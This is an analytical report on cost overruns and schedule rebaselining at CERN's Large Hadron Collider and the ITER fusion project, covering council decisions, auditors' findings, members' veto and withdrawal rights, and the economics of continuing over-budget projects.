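The first protons went round the LHC on 10 September 2008, about 17 months after the date in the Baseline Plan. Nine days later a faulty electrical connection between two magnets damaged part of the ring, and CERN had to repair 53 magnets. The first collisions came on 23 November 2009. High-energy collisions, which allowed the main research programme to begin, followed on 30 March 2010 at half the design energy.

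Physicists got a working collider almost three years later than the Council had expected in 2002, and about five years later than it had expected in 1996. Maiani attributes roughly half of the three-year delay to the accident and half to the pipes that distribute liquid helium around the ring, which did not meet their specification when they arrived. CERN had to take over making them.

The new baseline proved much more accurate on cost. CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* puts the materials for the machine and its experimental areas at 3,756 million francs, and CERN's accounts of May 2009 give the staff cost.

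| | Estimate, December 2002 (million francs) | Final figure (million francs) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 3,743 | 3,756 | +0.3% |
| CERN staff | 1,059 | 1,236 | +17% |
| Total | 4,802 | 4,992 | +4% |

The staff figure presumably rose because people had to work on the LHC for longer. It dates from six months before the collider restarted, so it may leave out some of the repair work. CERN also paid for its share of the detectors and computing, which brought its total bill to about 6.5 billion francs, including 2.2 billion for staff.

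The LHC overran the 2002 cost figure by 4%. The materials alone cost 44% more than the 1996 price of 2.6 billion francs, although the final cost includes inflation and several items that the original price excluded.

The External Review Committee's reforms deserve some of the credit for the 4%, but probably not most of it. By the end of 2002 CERN had signed all the large contracts, so it knew what the magnets would cost, whereas in 1996 it had been guessing. An estimate made after the contracts were signed ought to be good. A fair test of the new controls would need a project that had used them from the start.

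### The bill that came back in 2007

The decision not to raise contributions lasted about five years. In April 2007 Aymar, by then Director-General, explained its consequences to the agencies that funded the LHC's experiments. CERN would have to repay its banks 130 million francs that year, 300 to 350 million in each of the next three years, and about 130 million in 2011 (minutes in CERN, *24th Meeting of the LHC Resources Review Board*, 2007).

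These repayments total between 1.16 and 1.31 billion francs. The loan from the European Investment Bank was worth only about 440 million francs at the 2002 exchange rate, so CERN must have borrowed a great deal from other lenders.

Aymar said that without more money, CERN could run the LHC but do nothing new, and would have to cut its staff from 2,600 to 2,000. He wanted an extra 240 million francs. The Council agreed to that sum for 2008 to 2011, according to *Large Hadron Collider ready by May 2008*, a report from CORDIS, the EU's research news service.

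Aymar said the 240 million would pay for repairs to the laboratory's infrastructure, preparations for upgrading the LHC and research on future accelerators, so officially it was not money for the overrun. But the 2002 package had cut upkeep and accelerator research to help pay for the LHC, and the states were now paying to restore them. It seems fair to count at least part of the money as a delayed contribution to the overrun. The 2002 decision gave the governments more time, which may have been what they needed most, but CERN lost several years of research as a result.

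### Did the Council regain control?

Maiani calls the episode a success story in which the Council, management, reviewers and staff brought a large organisation back from the edge of disaster without a revolution. A good deal supports this view. Fifteen months after the Finance Committee first heard about the 850 million francs, the Council had a credible estimate, a plan to pay for it and a say over the contingency, and it had held contributions down. Halliday was less enthusiastic in the summer of 2002. He said the reforms were "not a solution to the lateness. Not to the overruns", although he accepted that delegates were at last beginning to get a clear picture.

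The main objection is that the Council approved the magnet contract on the same day that it set up the External Review Committee, before the reviewers had met and before management had a plan for finding the money. Physics World pointed out that the magnets had pushed the project over budget. CERN had by then spent about 1.45 billion francs on the LHC, including staff, or 30% of the eventual estimate, so in December 2001 it could in principle still have avoided most of the cost. Once the magnet makers had their contracts, stopping would have become much more expensive, and the review could change only how CERN finished the LHC.

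Management could reply that a review without a magnet price would have been worthless, since the magnets were the largest item in the budget. CERN had also been trying to get an acceptable price since 1999, and the companies might have asked for more if it had kept them waiting.

The objection is right about the order of events, but it would matter more if some government had wanted to stop the LHC, and there is little sign that any did. CERN had closed LEP a year earlier and had nearly finished taking it apart, so without the LHC the laboratory would have had no large collider.

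The Council missed a chance to bargain harder. CERN did not plan to award the magnet contracts until March 2002, because it first needed to know when the cable would arrive. The Council could have withheld its approval until then, when it would have had the interim report and the first savings plan. The cable was already holding up the schedule, so waiting three months might have done very little harm. Halliday and the other delegates who wanted deeper savings would then have had the largest contract in the project to bargain with, instead of 53 million francs.

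## How often has ITER's baseline been replaced, and what did its Council agree each time?

When CERN's Council replaced the LHC's baseline in 2002, it approved the new cost and the new schedule together. ITER's Council did the same in 2010 but does not seem to have done so since. In 2016 it approved a new schedule and left the cost to the members' governments, and in 2024 it formally approved neither.

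ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a gas so hot that atomic nuclei fuse. Outsiders tend to watch two dates in its plans. The first is the start of operation, which used to mean "first plasma", a brief test that the machine works. The second is the start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that fuse most easily. The second date matters more because ITER needs that fuel to reach its goal of 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating.

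The costs in this table differ in what they cover and in their price year, so they are comparable only where both match.

| Plan | Cost estimate | Start of operation | Deuterium-tritium operation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Europe's share: €2.7 billion (2008 prices). Whole project: about €6 billion (2008 prices, scaled up from Europe's share) | 2016 | early 2020s | The members signed the ITER agreement; there was no Council yet |
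| 2010 | Europe's share: €7.2 billion (2008 prices). Whole project: about €16 billion (2008 prices, scaled up in the same way) | November 2019 | 2027 | The Council approved scope, schedule and cost |
| 2016 | Europe's share: about €12 billion (2008 prices), or €18.2 billion up to 2035 with related activities (2017 prices). ITER Organization: about €4 billion extra (price year unclear) | December 2025 | 2035 | The Council approved the schedule, and the cost subject to each member's budget procedure |
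| 2024 | Europe's share: €25.8 billion (2024 prices). Probably the ITER Organization alone: about €5 billion extra (price year unclear) | 2034 | 2039 | The Council took note of the plan and endorsed it as a working plan |

### The first three plans

The seven members signed the ITER agreement in November 2006, and it came into force in October 2007. The price behind it came from a design that engineers had finished in 2001. The European Commission put Europe's share of construction at €2.7 billion in 2008 prices, and first plasma was supposed to follow in 2016. (World Nuclear News gives the original date as 2018, but managers adopted that target only in 2008.)

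The estimate proved too low when it was first seriously checked. By 2010 the Commission estimated Europe's cost at €7.2 billion in the same prices, 2.7 times the earlier figure. A design review had added components, including extra magnet coils to control the plasma, and raw materials had become more expensive. Splitting the manufacture of similar parts among several countries also cost more than ordering them from one supplier.

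At an extraordinary meeting in July 2010, the Council approved a baseline covering scope, schedule and cost. It could do this because the EU's governments had agreed earlier that month how much they would pay. This was the first baseline in the strict sense, because the 2006 figures were an estimate underlying a treaty, and there was no Council then to adopt them.

The 2010 dates lasted about five years. Bernard Bigot, who became Director-General in 2015, had the schedule rebuilt from the bottom up and concluded that December 2025 was the earliest technically possible date for first plasma. That date left no time for unexpected problems. CERN's 1996 cost estimate for the LHC similarly left little or no room for unexpected costs.

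In November 2016 the Council approved the new schedule but approved the cost only "ad referendum", meaning on condition that the members' governments agreed to it through their own budget procedures. The ITER Organization, the central body that assembles the machine, needed about €4 billion more. Europe's share was now about €12 billion in 2008 prices, more than four times the 2006 figure.

The following year the Commission published an estimate of €18.2 billion for Europe's obligations and associated activities up to 2035, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings* (2025). Much of the increase from €12 billion comes from using 2017 prices instead of 2008 prices and from counting more activities, so it does not represent a further overrun of 50%.

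### Why there is no agreed total

The members have never agreed on what ITER costs, because most of them pay their own manufacturers and nobody adds up the bills.

When a member promises a component, it signs a procurement arrangement with the ITER Organization. The arrangement gives the component a fixed value in credits, which the organization releases as the member reaches milestones and documents them. According to the *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) of Fusion for Energy, the Domestic Agency that buys Europe's components, a member has to earn the full value of an arrangement "independently of the actual cost incurred".

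Suppose an arrangement credits a member with 100 units for a magnet, and the manufacturer charges twice what the member expected. The member pays double but still receives 100 units, and ITER's central books don't change. If the manufacturer charges half the expected price, the member keeps the savings. The credits therefore record how the members have divided the work, not what they have paid for it.

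This is a sensible way to divide a project among countries with very different wages and currencies. It gives each member a reason to control its own costs and protects the others if a contract goes badly. But it also makes it much easier for the Council to agree on a schedule for the whole project than on a cost.

The members sometimes trade work, which makes the costs even harder to follow. South Korea originally had to make two of the nine steel sectors of ITER's vacuum vessel. In 2016 it agreed to take over two of Europe's. The cost of those two sectors moved from European to Korean accounts, so an outsider comparing Europe's estimates from before and after the change would need to adjust for it.

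Countries also disagree about what to count in a project's cost. Some include staff, contingency and future inflation, while others mostly count contracts. In 2018 the US Department of Energy put ITER's total at $65 billion, apparently by scaling up American costs, while the ITER Organization put it at about $22 billion.

Estimates of ITER's total cost still differ. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) quotes a total of €22 billion from the nuclear news agency NucNet, but Fusion for Energy expects to spend €25.8 billion on Europe's share alone. The two figures can't both be right if they cover the same costs. Scaling up from Europe's 45.6% share would put the whole project at about €57 billion. That is probably too high, since Europe supplies most of the buildings and some other members have lower labour costs, but the real total must be well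 above €22 billion.

### What changed in 2024

Pietro Barabaschi took over as Director-General in 2022 and began work on another baseline. ITER (2024) blamed the delays on the Covid-19 pandemic and on technical problems with components never made before. The worst problems were in parts already delivered. The edges of some vacuum vessel sectors were too irregular to weld as planned, and cooling pipes on the thermal shields had cracked. Repairs were still under way when Barabaschi presented the proposed baseline to the Council in June 2024.

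The 2024 plan also changed the order of work. Under the 2016 baseline, ITER would have produced its first plasma in an incomplete machine, which engineers would then have reopened several times to install the rest. The new plan drops this early test, and engineers will install much more of the machine and test more of its components before switching it on, so that real research can begin soon afterwards.

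Barabaschi said at a press conference in early July that research operation would start in 2034, the magnets would reach full energy in 2036, and deuterium-tritium operation would begin in 2039. He put the extra cost at about €5 billion.

How late this makes ITER depends on which date one uses:

- Deuterium-tritium operation moves from 2035 to 2039, a delay of four years.
- The European Court of Auditors compares the end of assembly, which moves from 2025 to 2035, a delay of ten years.
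- The end of the whole project moves from 2042 to 2059, a delay of 17 years.

ITER's managers have reason to prefer the four-year figure, and a decent argument for it. First plasma in 2025 would have been little more than a demonstration, whereas governments are paying for fusion research. But the four-year figure counts from the old date of 2035, which nobody could still have met by 2024. Most of the delay had therefore already happened before it was disclosed in the new plan. The 17-year figure may matter most to finance ministries, because members will also have to pay for ITER while it runs.

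The extra cost is also unclear. The auditors report that Europe's contributions will rise by around €4.2 billion and that all the other members will have to contribute more too. But if €5 billion were the increase for the whole project, Europe's share would be only about €2.3 billion. The €5 billion most likely covers the ITER Organization's costs and leaves out most of what the Domestic Agencies will spend on their own components.

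Even a complete cost figure would not give a clean measure of the overrun, because the machine itself has changed. The auditors list several changes in scope:

- The inner wall will have a surface of tungsten instead of beryllium, which is safer and should reduce costs in the long run.
- A tungsten wall requires more heating, so ITER needs another 48 gyrotrons, which are powerful microwave generators. Fusion for Energy has offered to supply up to 16 of them if Europe can pay correspondingly less in cash.
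- The hot cells, where workers will deal with contaminated components, will be much smaller and simpler until 2050.

Some of these changes add cost now and others postpone it. The smaller hot cells reduce near-term costs by leaving a second stage for later, and a funder who sees only the near-term figure could mistake the postponement for a saving.

### A working plan that nobody has approved

The Council did not adopt the new baseline at its June 2024 meeting. ITER announced that the proposal, "including the increased cost", would be evaluated further and that recommendations would come back to the Council.

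According to the auditors, the Council took note of the revised baselines but did not formally approve them. It endorsed their use as a working plan for monitoring progress and managing the project, "without prejudice to overall costs and annual budgetary procedures".

Taking note of a plan only acknowledges receiving it. The endorsement went further, because it let the ITER Organization and the Domestic Agencies organise their work around the new dates and measure progress against them. In the terms used for the telescope, this gave the engineers a new baseline. But the project did not get a new financial envelope, because the reservation about costs left every government free to say later that it had never agreed to the price.

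The Council has returned to the subject several times since then. In November 2024 the delegations endorsed "the overall approach" of the new baseline and asked for further efforts to reduce risks and costs (ITER, 2024). Endorsing the approach did not necessarily mean accepting the cost, and when the auditors adopted their report in September 2025, they still described the baselines as not yet formally adopted.

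In June 2025 the Council "reviewed the phased approach to the baseline", and ITER said it would "continue to execute according to Phase 1 of Baseline 2024" (ITER, 2025). Phase 1 runs until the end of 2028.

Phase 1 is a construction period, separate from the first phase of experiments, which would not begin until about 2034. By the end of 2028, the ITER Organization should have all nine sector modules in place and be well into joining them. But much of the machine will still be unfinished, and the plan's most expensive commitment, to operate ITER until 2059, falls well outside Phase 1. Phase 1, which the organization is now carrying out, covers about four and a half of the fifteen years between when the Council first saw the plan and deuterium-tritium operation.

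There is a good case for proceeding in phases. The Council doesn't have to decide in 2025 on costs that will arise in the 2040s, and by 2028 it should know whether the vessel can be welded as planned. CERN's Council also let work go ahead in 2002 before settling how to finance the rest of the LHC, but it voted on the full cost six months later. ITER's public statements give no date for a vote on what follows Phase 1, so the phase could end with another decision to carry on for a few years.

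The two later statements give no sign that the position has changed. In November 2025 the Council praised the project's performance, and in June 2026 it "expressed its appreciation for the overall project execution under Baseline 2024", according to ITER (2026). Neither statement mentions a total cost or a formal approval. Fusion for Energy's accounts, which its accounting officer signed in May 2026, describe Baseline 2024 as "supported by the ITER Council in 2024". This wording suggests that the Council had still not approved the baseline by then.

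The Council usually meets each November, but ITER does not appear to have published a statement from a November 2026 meeting by early December. So, on the public evidence, the full baseline and its cost remain unapproved more than two years after Barabaschi proposed them.

Formal reapproval matters even though ITER's members are still delivering components and voting annual budgets. Those budgets commit governments to one year at a time, while a reapproval would make them decide whether they still want the project at its full remaining cost. The Council's wording has made it easy for them to avoid that decision since 2024.

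### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors checks the EU's accounts, so its findings concern Europe's share. At the end of 2023, Fusion for Energy's estimate at completion was €21.2 billion, or €21.6 billion in 2024 prices. A year later it had risen to €25.8 billion. The auditors say the new baseline was the main reason for the increase.

The increase is 19.4% after adjusting for prices and 21.7% without the adjustment. Whether it exceeded a 20% threshold would therefore have depended on which figure the rule used, as it would have for the LHC in 2001.

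Neither percentage measures Europe's overrun well, because the starting figure, the 2023 estimate, was wrong. The auditors had already criticised it as much too low. Fusion for Energy had calculated it from the milestones and cost assumptions of 2016, without allowing for later technical changes. Some of the increase that appeared in 2024 had presumably built up over several years. The last figure with any political approval dates from 2016 and 2017. The increase since then is more than 20%, but differences in prices and coverage make it hard to say how much more.

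General inflation explains little of this. In its 2025 accounts, Fusion for Energy puts the effect of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine on its estimate at €224 million in 2008 prices. Even converted to 2024 prices, that would be a small fraction of €4.2 billion.

The auditors also noted that the new schedule runs past the end of the ITER agreement, which lasts 35 years and expires in 2042, only three years after deuterium-tritium operation is due to start. The Council can extend the agreement by ten years, to 2052, but the plan runs until 2059. The members would have to negotiate a new legal basis for the last seven years.

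A French government decree sets a nearer deadline, requiring the reactor to be in operation before April 2037 unless France grants an extension. The new plan leaves a margin of two or three years. That is shorter than the delay in every previous rebaselining except the first, in 2010, which delayed first plasma by three years.

The auditors also mentioned the less tangible risks that fusion projects elsewhere may make ITER less relevant before it produces results, and that future European budgets may not cover the higher contributions. They said Fusion for Energy's risk register did not adequately show the risks from the new baseline. Fusion for Energy planned to consider in 2025 whether to add them.

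The auditors accepted that the 2016 baseline had to change, and that simplifying the work was a reasonable way to deal with the delays. But they criticised Europe's agency for starting to rely on the new plan while its cost and legal basis were still uncertain.

### Why ITER is now ahead of schedule

In November 2025 the Council announced that ITER's schedule and cost performance indices had been above 1.0 for both 2024 and 2025, meaning that the project was "somewhat ahead of schedule while spending less than anticipated in the Baseline 2024" (ITER, 2025).

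These are good results, and the announcement was honest about what they referred to. ITER could be ahead of schedule one month before December 2025, when it had been due to produce its first plasma, because the new baseline changed the planned work and the planned cost on which both indices depend.

The telescope shows how large the effect can be. Its states originally budgeted €10 million for each dish. After rebaselining, they have €875 million for the last 70, or €12.5 million each. Suppose the next dish costs €12.25 million. Its cost index would be 12.5 / 12.25, or 1.02, against the new baseline and 10 / 12.25, or 0.82, against the original. The dish would be 2% under its new budget but 22.5% over the amount the states first agreed to pay.

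ITER's sector modules show the same thing for the schedule. Each module combines a section of the vacuum vessel with two large magnet coils and a thermal shield. The ITER Organization installed the seventh of the nine in late November 2026, about six months ahead of Baseline 2024 but more than a year behind the 2016 baseline. Under the 2016 baseline, all nine should have been in place and welded together before the end of 2025.

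The 2024 index is somewhat weaker evidence than the 2025 result. Barabaschi submitted the new baseline in June 2024, when almost half of the work that the index measures for that year had already happened, so managers already knew the progress for those months when they set the schedule. They had to set the 2025 targets in advance.

ITER did not say in its announcement how far above 1.0 the indices were, or how much of the Domestic Agencies' own spending they included. Fusion for Energy publishes a simpler index, which divides the number of milestones it has completed by the number that were due. For 2025 the index was 0.91, its highest ever. This suggests that some of the work was running late even by the new plan. It doesn't contradict ITER's figures, because counting milestones is different from measuring the value of the work, and the index covers only Europe, one of seven members.

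ITER could deal with most of this by publishing the indices against both the old and new baselines. Those measured against the old baseline would be of some use to a parliament that approved money based on the 2016 plan, though not to an engineer deciding what to install next month.

### The case for a new baseline

By 2024 the ITER Organization no longer intended to produce the first plasma planned in the 2016 baseline, or to build the wall specified in it. Nearly every task was also years behind its schedule, so nobody could have used the old dates to tell contractors when to deliver.

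The old baseline had also made the cost forecasts less accurate. While the 2016 dates were officially in force, Fusion for Energy kept using them in its estimate at completion, so it reported a figure billions of euros too low. After it switched to the 2024 dates, the auditors closed their complaint about the estimate. Rebaselining exposed an overrun in this case, although its effect on the indices shows that it can also hide them.

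Assembly since then supports Barabaschi's plan. The first sector module went into the pit in April 2025, and the second followed in June, about six weeks early. When the sixth was in place at the end of July 2026, the project was almost six months ahead of schedule. The ITER Organization said that its teams had learned from each lift how to do the next one faster.

The seventh lift was the hardest so far, because the module had to fit between two others already in position. According to Voltgrid News, the load weighed about 1,400 tonnes with its lifting rig, and the crew expected 48 millimetres of clearance on either side at the tightest point. The operation took about 24 hours. In July the ITER Organization expected to install the last module in mid-2027. Its assembly manager, Jens Reich, now expects to finish by early spring.

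The supply of parts has improved as well. South Korea had delivered the last of its four vacuum vessel sectors by June 2025, and Europe completed the last of its five in October 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). The French nuclear regulator has agreed to exempt the vessel from a set of rules on pressure equipment, which ITER expects will save time and money.

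This is much better than ITER's performance under the 2016 baseline, and it would be unfair to credit easier targets alone. Still, the project may be ahead partly because the schedule is cautious. A new Director-General who has just announced a long delay has good reason to choose dates the project can beat, and after the experience of 2016 the members should probably want such dates.

Work on the modules should also improve with practice, because the nine are nearly alike. The ITER Organization will next align the nine sectors and weld them into a single chamber about 19 metres across, which it will do only once. The six months could be lost quickly if the welding goes badly. Even if it goes well and the machine is mostly on schedule at the end of Phase 1, the Council will still have to decide whether to approve the cost of finishing it.

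## What could ITER's members refuse, and why have they kept paying?

Any one of ITER's seven members can block an increase in the project's total budget. This veto has limited power, because a member that uses it must still deliver the components it has promised, and no member could leave during the first ten years. These rules are in the ITER Agreement, which the Official Journal of the European Union published in 2006 as the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*.

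### What a member can block

Under Article 6(8), the Council must agree unanimously to set the total budget for each phase of the project and the "allowable ranges for adjustment" around it, change how the members share the cost, or take out a loan. The annual budget is easier to pass because members who can't reach consensus can vote on it, with votes weighted by their contributions (Articles 6(9) and 6(10)).

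A member can therefore lose a vote on next year's spending. But the Director-General must keep each annual budget within the agreed total (Article 7(4)), so the other members shouldn't be able to raise the total through annual votes. It is less clear how well this protection works now that ITER is following a plan whose total cost the Council hasn't approved.

None of the Agreement's 29 articles sets a percentage overrun that triggers reapproval. The closest thing is the range for adjustment, whose size the Agreement leaves to the Council. If an annual update went outside that range, the Director-General would presumably need a new unanimous decision on the total. But the members wouldn't be obliged to reconsider the project, and none of them would gain a right to leave.

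The veto also covers only part of what a member pays, because members must supply the components they have promised, whatever those cost. According to the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017), the ITER Organization also kept changing specifications, and for years the members' Domestic Agencies had to pay for the results. In 2015 the Council set up a Reserve Fund, funded from the members' cash contributions, to compensate the agencies. This gave the ITER Organization a reason to make fewer changes.

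Europe used its veto once, in November 2009, when it refused to adopt the ITER Organization's proposal to start operation by the end of 2018. The schedule was too risky and too expensive, according to the European Commission's *Status of the ITER Project* (2010). No other member took Europe's side, and several criticised it. Even so, by May 2010 there was a new schedule with a start in November 2019, and the members had agreed to replace ITER's top management. The Council approved the baseline that July, but the cost had not come down.

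### What a member owes if it leaves

Article 26 allows any member except the host to give notice of withdrawal once the Agreement has been in force for ten years, a point it reached in October 2017. The host, which therefore cannot withdraw, is Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, through which the EU takes part. Euratom bears by far the largest share of the cost.

A member that gave notice in December 2026 would leave at the end of 2027, but it would still owe its contribution to construction. The table shows what it would save, using the 2001 estimates on which the members negotiated the Agreement.

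| Phase | Estimate (million euros, 2001 values) | Europe's share | US and Japan, each | Other four, each | Still owed by a member that leaves before operation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 5,073 | 45.5% | 9.1% | 9.1% | Yes |
| Operation for 20 years | 4,847 | 34% | 13% | 10% | No |
| De-activation | 281 | 34% | 13% | 10% | Apparently not |
| Decommissioning fund | 530 | 34% | 13% | 10% | No, but a member that leaves during operation owes it |

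On these figures, the United States or Japan could have saved about 60% of its lifetime bill by leaving just before operation. Construction has become several times more expensive since the figures were drawn up, so the saving would probably be a smaller share now. Just before operation would also be a strange time to leave, because the member would have helped pay for the machine and then given up the experiments.

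ITER's delays have extended the period in which members can leave without paying for decommissioning. The 2024 plan adds nine years to it.

It is unclear what a departing member would owe if construction costs had risen. Under Article 8(2), the Council can update contributions only by unanimity. A member might argue that it owed the components and cash it had promised, but no share of an increase it had vetoed. The other members would surely disagree, and Article 25 might not settle the matter, because arbitration requires both sides' consent.

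### The limits in Europe's budget

The Agreement sets no limit on costs, so the only limits are in the members' own budgets. In *ITER status and possible way forward* (May 2010), the European Commission warned that Europe was €1.4 billion short for 2012 and 2013 alone. It considered borrowing from the European Investment Bank, as CERN had done for the LHC, but Fusion for Energy had no income to repay a loan. The Commission asked the EU's governments either to contribute more money directly or to raise the ceilings in the EU budget, and it wanted a cap on costs in either case.

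In July 2010 the governments agreed to cap Europe's spending at €6.6 billion for 2007 to 2020, below the €7.2 billion that Fusion for Energy had estimated, according to Agence Europe's *Commission proposes plan for refinancing ITER*. The cap is in 2008 values, so it excludes later inflation.

The estimate consisted of €6.6 billion for ITER and €650 million for Fusion for Energy's running costs and other activities. The cap had to cover both, so Europe started with 9% less than its own estimate. The cap also left out €663 million that the Commission had proposed for contingencies, according to the European Parliament's *2014 discharge* (2016).

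The governments took another 17 months, until December 2011, to agree on how to pay for 2012 and 2013. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden abstained (Agence Europe, *Agreement on supplementary ITER costs for 2012 and 2013*, 2011).

By November 2014 Fusion for Energy expected to need €428 million more than it had. A year later it put the overruns on its components at over €2 billion. Europe could still plan to stay under the cap, because the cap covered only spending up to 2020. The governments had expected construction to finish by then, and when it fell behind, much of the cost moved into the next budget. A limit of this kind can make a late project look well controlled, because it leaves out the cost of postponed work.

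The later limits also apply to fixed periods. The first row below includes France's contribution, and the other two cover only the EU budget.

| Period | Estimated need (€ billion) | Limit (€ billion) | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2020 | 7.25 | 6.6 | 2008 |
| 2021–2027 | 6.1 | 5.61 | current |
| 2028–2034 | no comparable figure | 5.79 (proposed) | current |

The estimate for 2021 to 2027 comes from a 2018 proposal reproduced by EU Monitor, and the €5.61 billion comes from Science Business. The figure for 2028 onwards is in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the research and training programme* (2025). The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an EU advisory body that supports the spending, says about €4 billion of that figure would cover 2028 to 2032.

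The proposed limit is 3% higher than the current one. With inflation of 2% a year, it would buy about 10% less, even though Fusion for Energy's estimate at completion has just risen by €4.2 billion. Europe won't necessarily run short, because ITER's costs now stretch over a much longer period. But the seven-year budgets make it hard for Europe to approve a total. In 2017 the European Commission sought permission to approve ITER's new baseline only "ad referendum", partly because the EU had not yet decided its budget after 2020.

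The EU's governments have to adopt the new programme unanimously, so any one of the 27 can delay the money. Europe still has a duty to help build ITER and no right to leave, and a long enough delay would put it in breach of the Agreement.

The European Parliament has also tried to apply pressure. Every year it decides whether to grant "discharge", its formal approval of how an EU body spent a past budget. In April 2016 its budgetary control committee recommended postponing discharge for Fusion for Energy's 2014 budget, as the European Parliament reported, and the full Parliament agreed by 594 votes to 30. Members were worried about rising costs and an unrealistic schedule. That October they granted discharge by 436 votes to 170, according to the European Parliament. The Commission attributed the change to general progress and the revision of the baseline. Even a refusal would have concerned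 money that Fusion for Energy had already spent.

### The American exit

The United States left ITER once, before any treaty bound it to stay. In the 1990s it was one of four partners designing a larger, more expensive version of the machine. In 1998 Congress refused to keep funding the work, and the United States had left by the end of 1999. Europe, Japan and Russia carried on and in 2001 finished a design with a third of the fusion power at roughly half the cost. President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would rejoin.

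The United States lost little by leaving because the partners had paid only for design and research. It kept what it had learned and rejoined a project with a much lower price. Its exit does not fully explain the lower price, since no government had been willing to pay for the larger machine and the partners were already looking for savings.

Congress has had doubts since then, but it has never withdrawn from the Agreement. For 2008 it provided about $11 million of the $160 million that the government had requested for ITER. In the mid-2010s, several Senate spending bills would have ended American funding, but each time the final budget kept some of it.

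Paying late may be the most practical way for a member to refuse. The ITER Agreement's 29 articles contain no fine or loss of votes for late payment, so a parliament can hold money back for a year without the member leaving ITER. But the member still owes the money, and the delay can raise costs for everyone.

### Why money already spent makes refusal harder

Suppose a project will be worth 12 when it is finished, and the states approve it at a cost of 10. The estimated total cost then rises to 17. If the states had known this at the start, they would have said no.

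If they have already spent 6, finishing will cost another 11 and give them something worth 12. They should continue, even though the project as a whole will lose 5. If they have spent only 1, they still have to pay 16 to get 12, and they should stop. In general:

continue if value when finished > estimate at completion − money already spent

In this example, if the states can't recover what they have spent, continuing becomes better than stopping once they have spent 5. If stopping would cost 2, for instance in penalties to contractors, that point comes at 3. An overrun can therefore end a project if it is discovered early, but not if it is discovered a few years later, which gives managers a reason to report it late.

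Europe's decision in 2010 looks more like the case where the states had spent 1. The estimated cost of its share had risen from €2.7 billion to €7.2 billion, and Euratom expected to need only about €1.3 billion of that for the first five years, up to the end of 2011. Roughly €6 billion remained, more than twice the original estimate for the share. Money already spent can't explain why Europe continued, unless its governments had always thought ITER was worth far more than they had agreed to pay.

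By 2017 Europe had more to lose by leaving. It had spent over €5 billion and expected to spend another €10.3 billion between 2021 and 2035, according to Research Professional News' *Iter to cost Europe €10bn* (2017). Continuing made sense only if the results would be worth at least the remaining cost, which was about twice what Europe had already spent. Nobody has a reliable figure for what the results will be worth. The Commission cites a study that puts ITER's return on investment at around 1:1, but one could probably say the same of many other public projects.

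The ITER Agreement's ban on withdrawal explains more of why the members kept paying. Europe couldn't leave in 2010, and no other member could leave until 2017, so the ban covered the years when leaving would have made most sense.

The rule on construction costs has a similar effect on each member separately. Suppose ten equal members share the project in the example and have spent 1 between them. Each faces a remaining bill of 1.6 for a benefit worth 1.2, so together they should stop. But a member that leaves alone on ITER's terms still pays the 1.6 and loses the 1.2, so every member stays. They can avoid the remaining bill only by ending the project together, and Article 24(6) requires all of them to agree, so one member that values the project more than the others can keep them all in it.

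Such a rule makes sense because one departure can lead to others, but it protects bad projects as much as good ones.

Governments also had reasons to continue that had little to do with fusion. By the end of 2015, Europe had awarded about €3.6 billion in ITER contracts, and the contracts and research grants had gone to at least 20 EU countries. In-kind contributions let a government spend much of its share at home, so a minister who wanted to cancel ITER would have to cancel work for local companies.

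### When the new estimate is wrong too

The comparison between remaining cost and value depends on a forecast from a project whose last forecast has just proved wrong. In the example, the states continue because 11 is less than 12. If the remaining work costs 10% more than expected, the total is 12.1 and they should have stopped.

The mistake can also happen again. Suppose they continue and spend another 6, for a total of 12, and the estimate then rises to 23. The remaining cost is again 11, so they should still go on. They end up paying 23 for something worth 12, although every decision was right on the figures they had.

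ITER's record gives funders reason to worry about this. In 2010 the Commission wrote that Europe's new estimates were "not foreseen to undergo material variation in the short term". It later acknowledged that the project had again faced delays and overruns since at least 2012, partly because the 2010 figures were based on an immature design.

Funders can protect themselves by adding a margin to any new estimate, and the size of that margin should depend on how much of the remaining work has a firm price. If the states in the example assumed that the remaining 11 would overrun by 70%, as the original estimate did, they would expect to pay almost 19 and would stop. That assumption would often be too pessimistic. CERN's 2002 estimate for the LHC, which it made after signing the large contracts, was only 4% too low.

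States that always pay also encourage low first estimates. A promoter who knows that the true cost is 17 can ask for 10 and wait until the states have spent 6 before revealing the true cost. To discourage this, governments would sometimes have to stop a project that was worth finishing. In the example, stopping after 6 loses 6 and finishing loses 5, so stopping costs 1 more. If stopping might prevent another project that would also lose 5, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of preventing that project is better than one in five.

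This is harder for several governments to do together. They all lose the project, while whoever funds the next one benefits from the lesson. CERN's member states expect to build more accelerators, so they might think it worthwhile, but ITER's seven members may never build anything else together.

There is little evidence that anyone deliberately set ITER's first price too low. The Commission called the 2001 estimates "rough and tight" and noted that the design had been too generic for companies to bid on. But a funder who always pays will get careless estimates as well as dishonest ones, because nobody is penalized for either.

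### The extension vote due by 2036

ITER's members will have another chance to refuse when they decide whether to extend the Agreement, which expires in October 2042. Article 24(1) reserves the last five years for shutting the machine down, unless France accepts a shorter period. Without an extension, ITER should begin shutting down in October 2037, two years before it is due to start deuterium-tritium operation, its main purpose.

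The Council must decide unanimously on any extension at least six years before the Agreement expires, which means by October 2036. The European Court of Auditors lists a refusal by one or more members among the project's legal risks. An extension can't change the framework for the members' contributions. It also can't reach 2059, when the 2024 plan ends, so the members would have to amend the Agreement to cover the whole plan, and all seven would have to ratify the amendment under Article 28.

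By 2036 the members should have paid for most of the construction, so the remaining-cost argument will strongly favour an extension. A member that wants something in return for its agreement will have considerable bargaining power, because the others will lose most of what they paid for if it refuses.

The argument would weaken if researchers answered ITER's questions on other machines first. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission announced plans for a pilot plant that would use magnetic fusion, as ITER does, and be developed in parallel. The Commission expects interested member states to build and pay for it, which would leave the others free to stay out (*First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition*, 2026).

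## How does the European Space Agency's 20% rule work?

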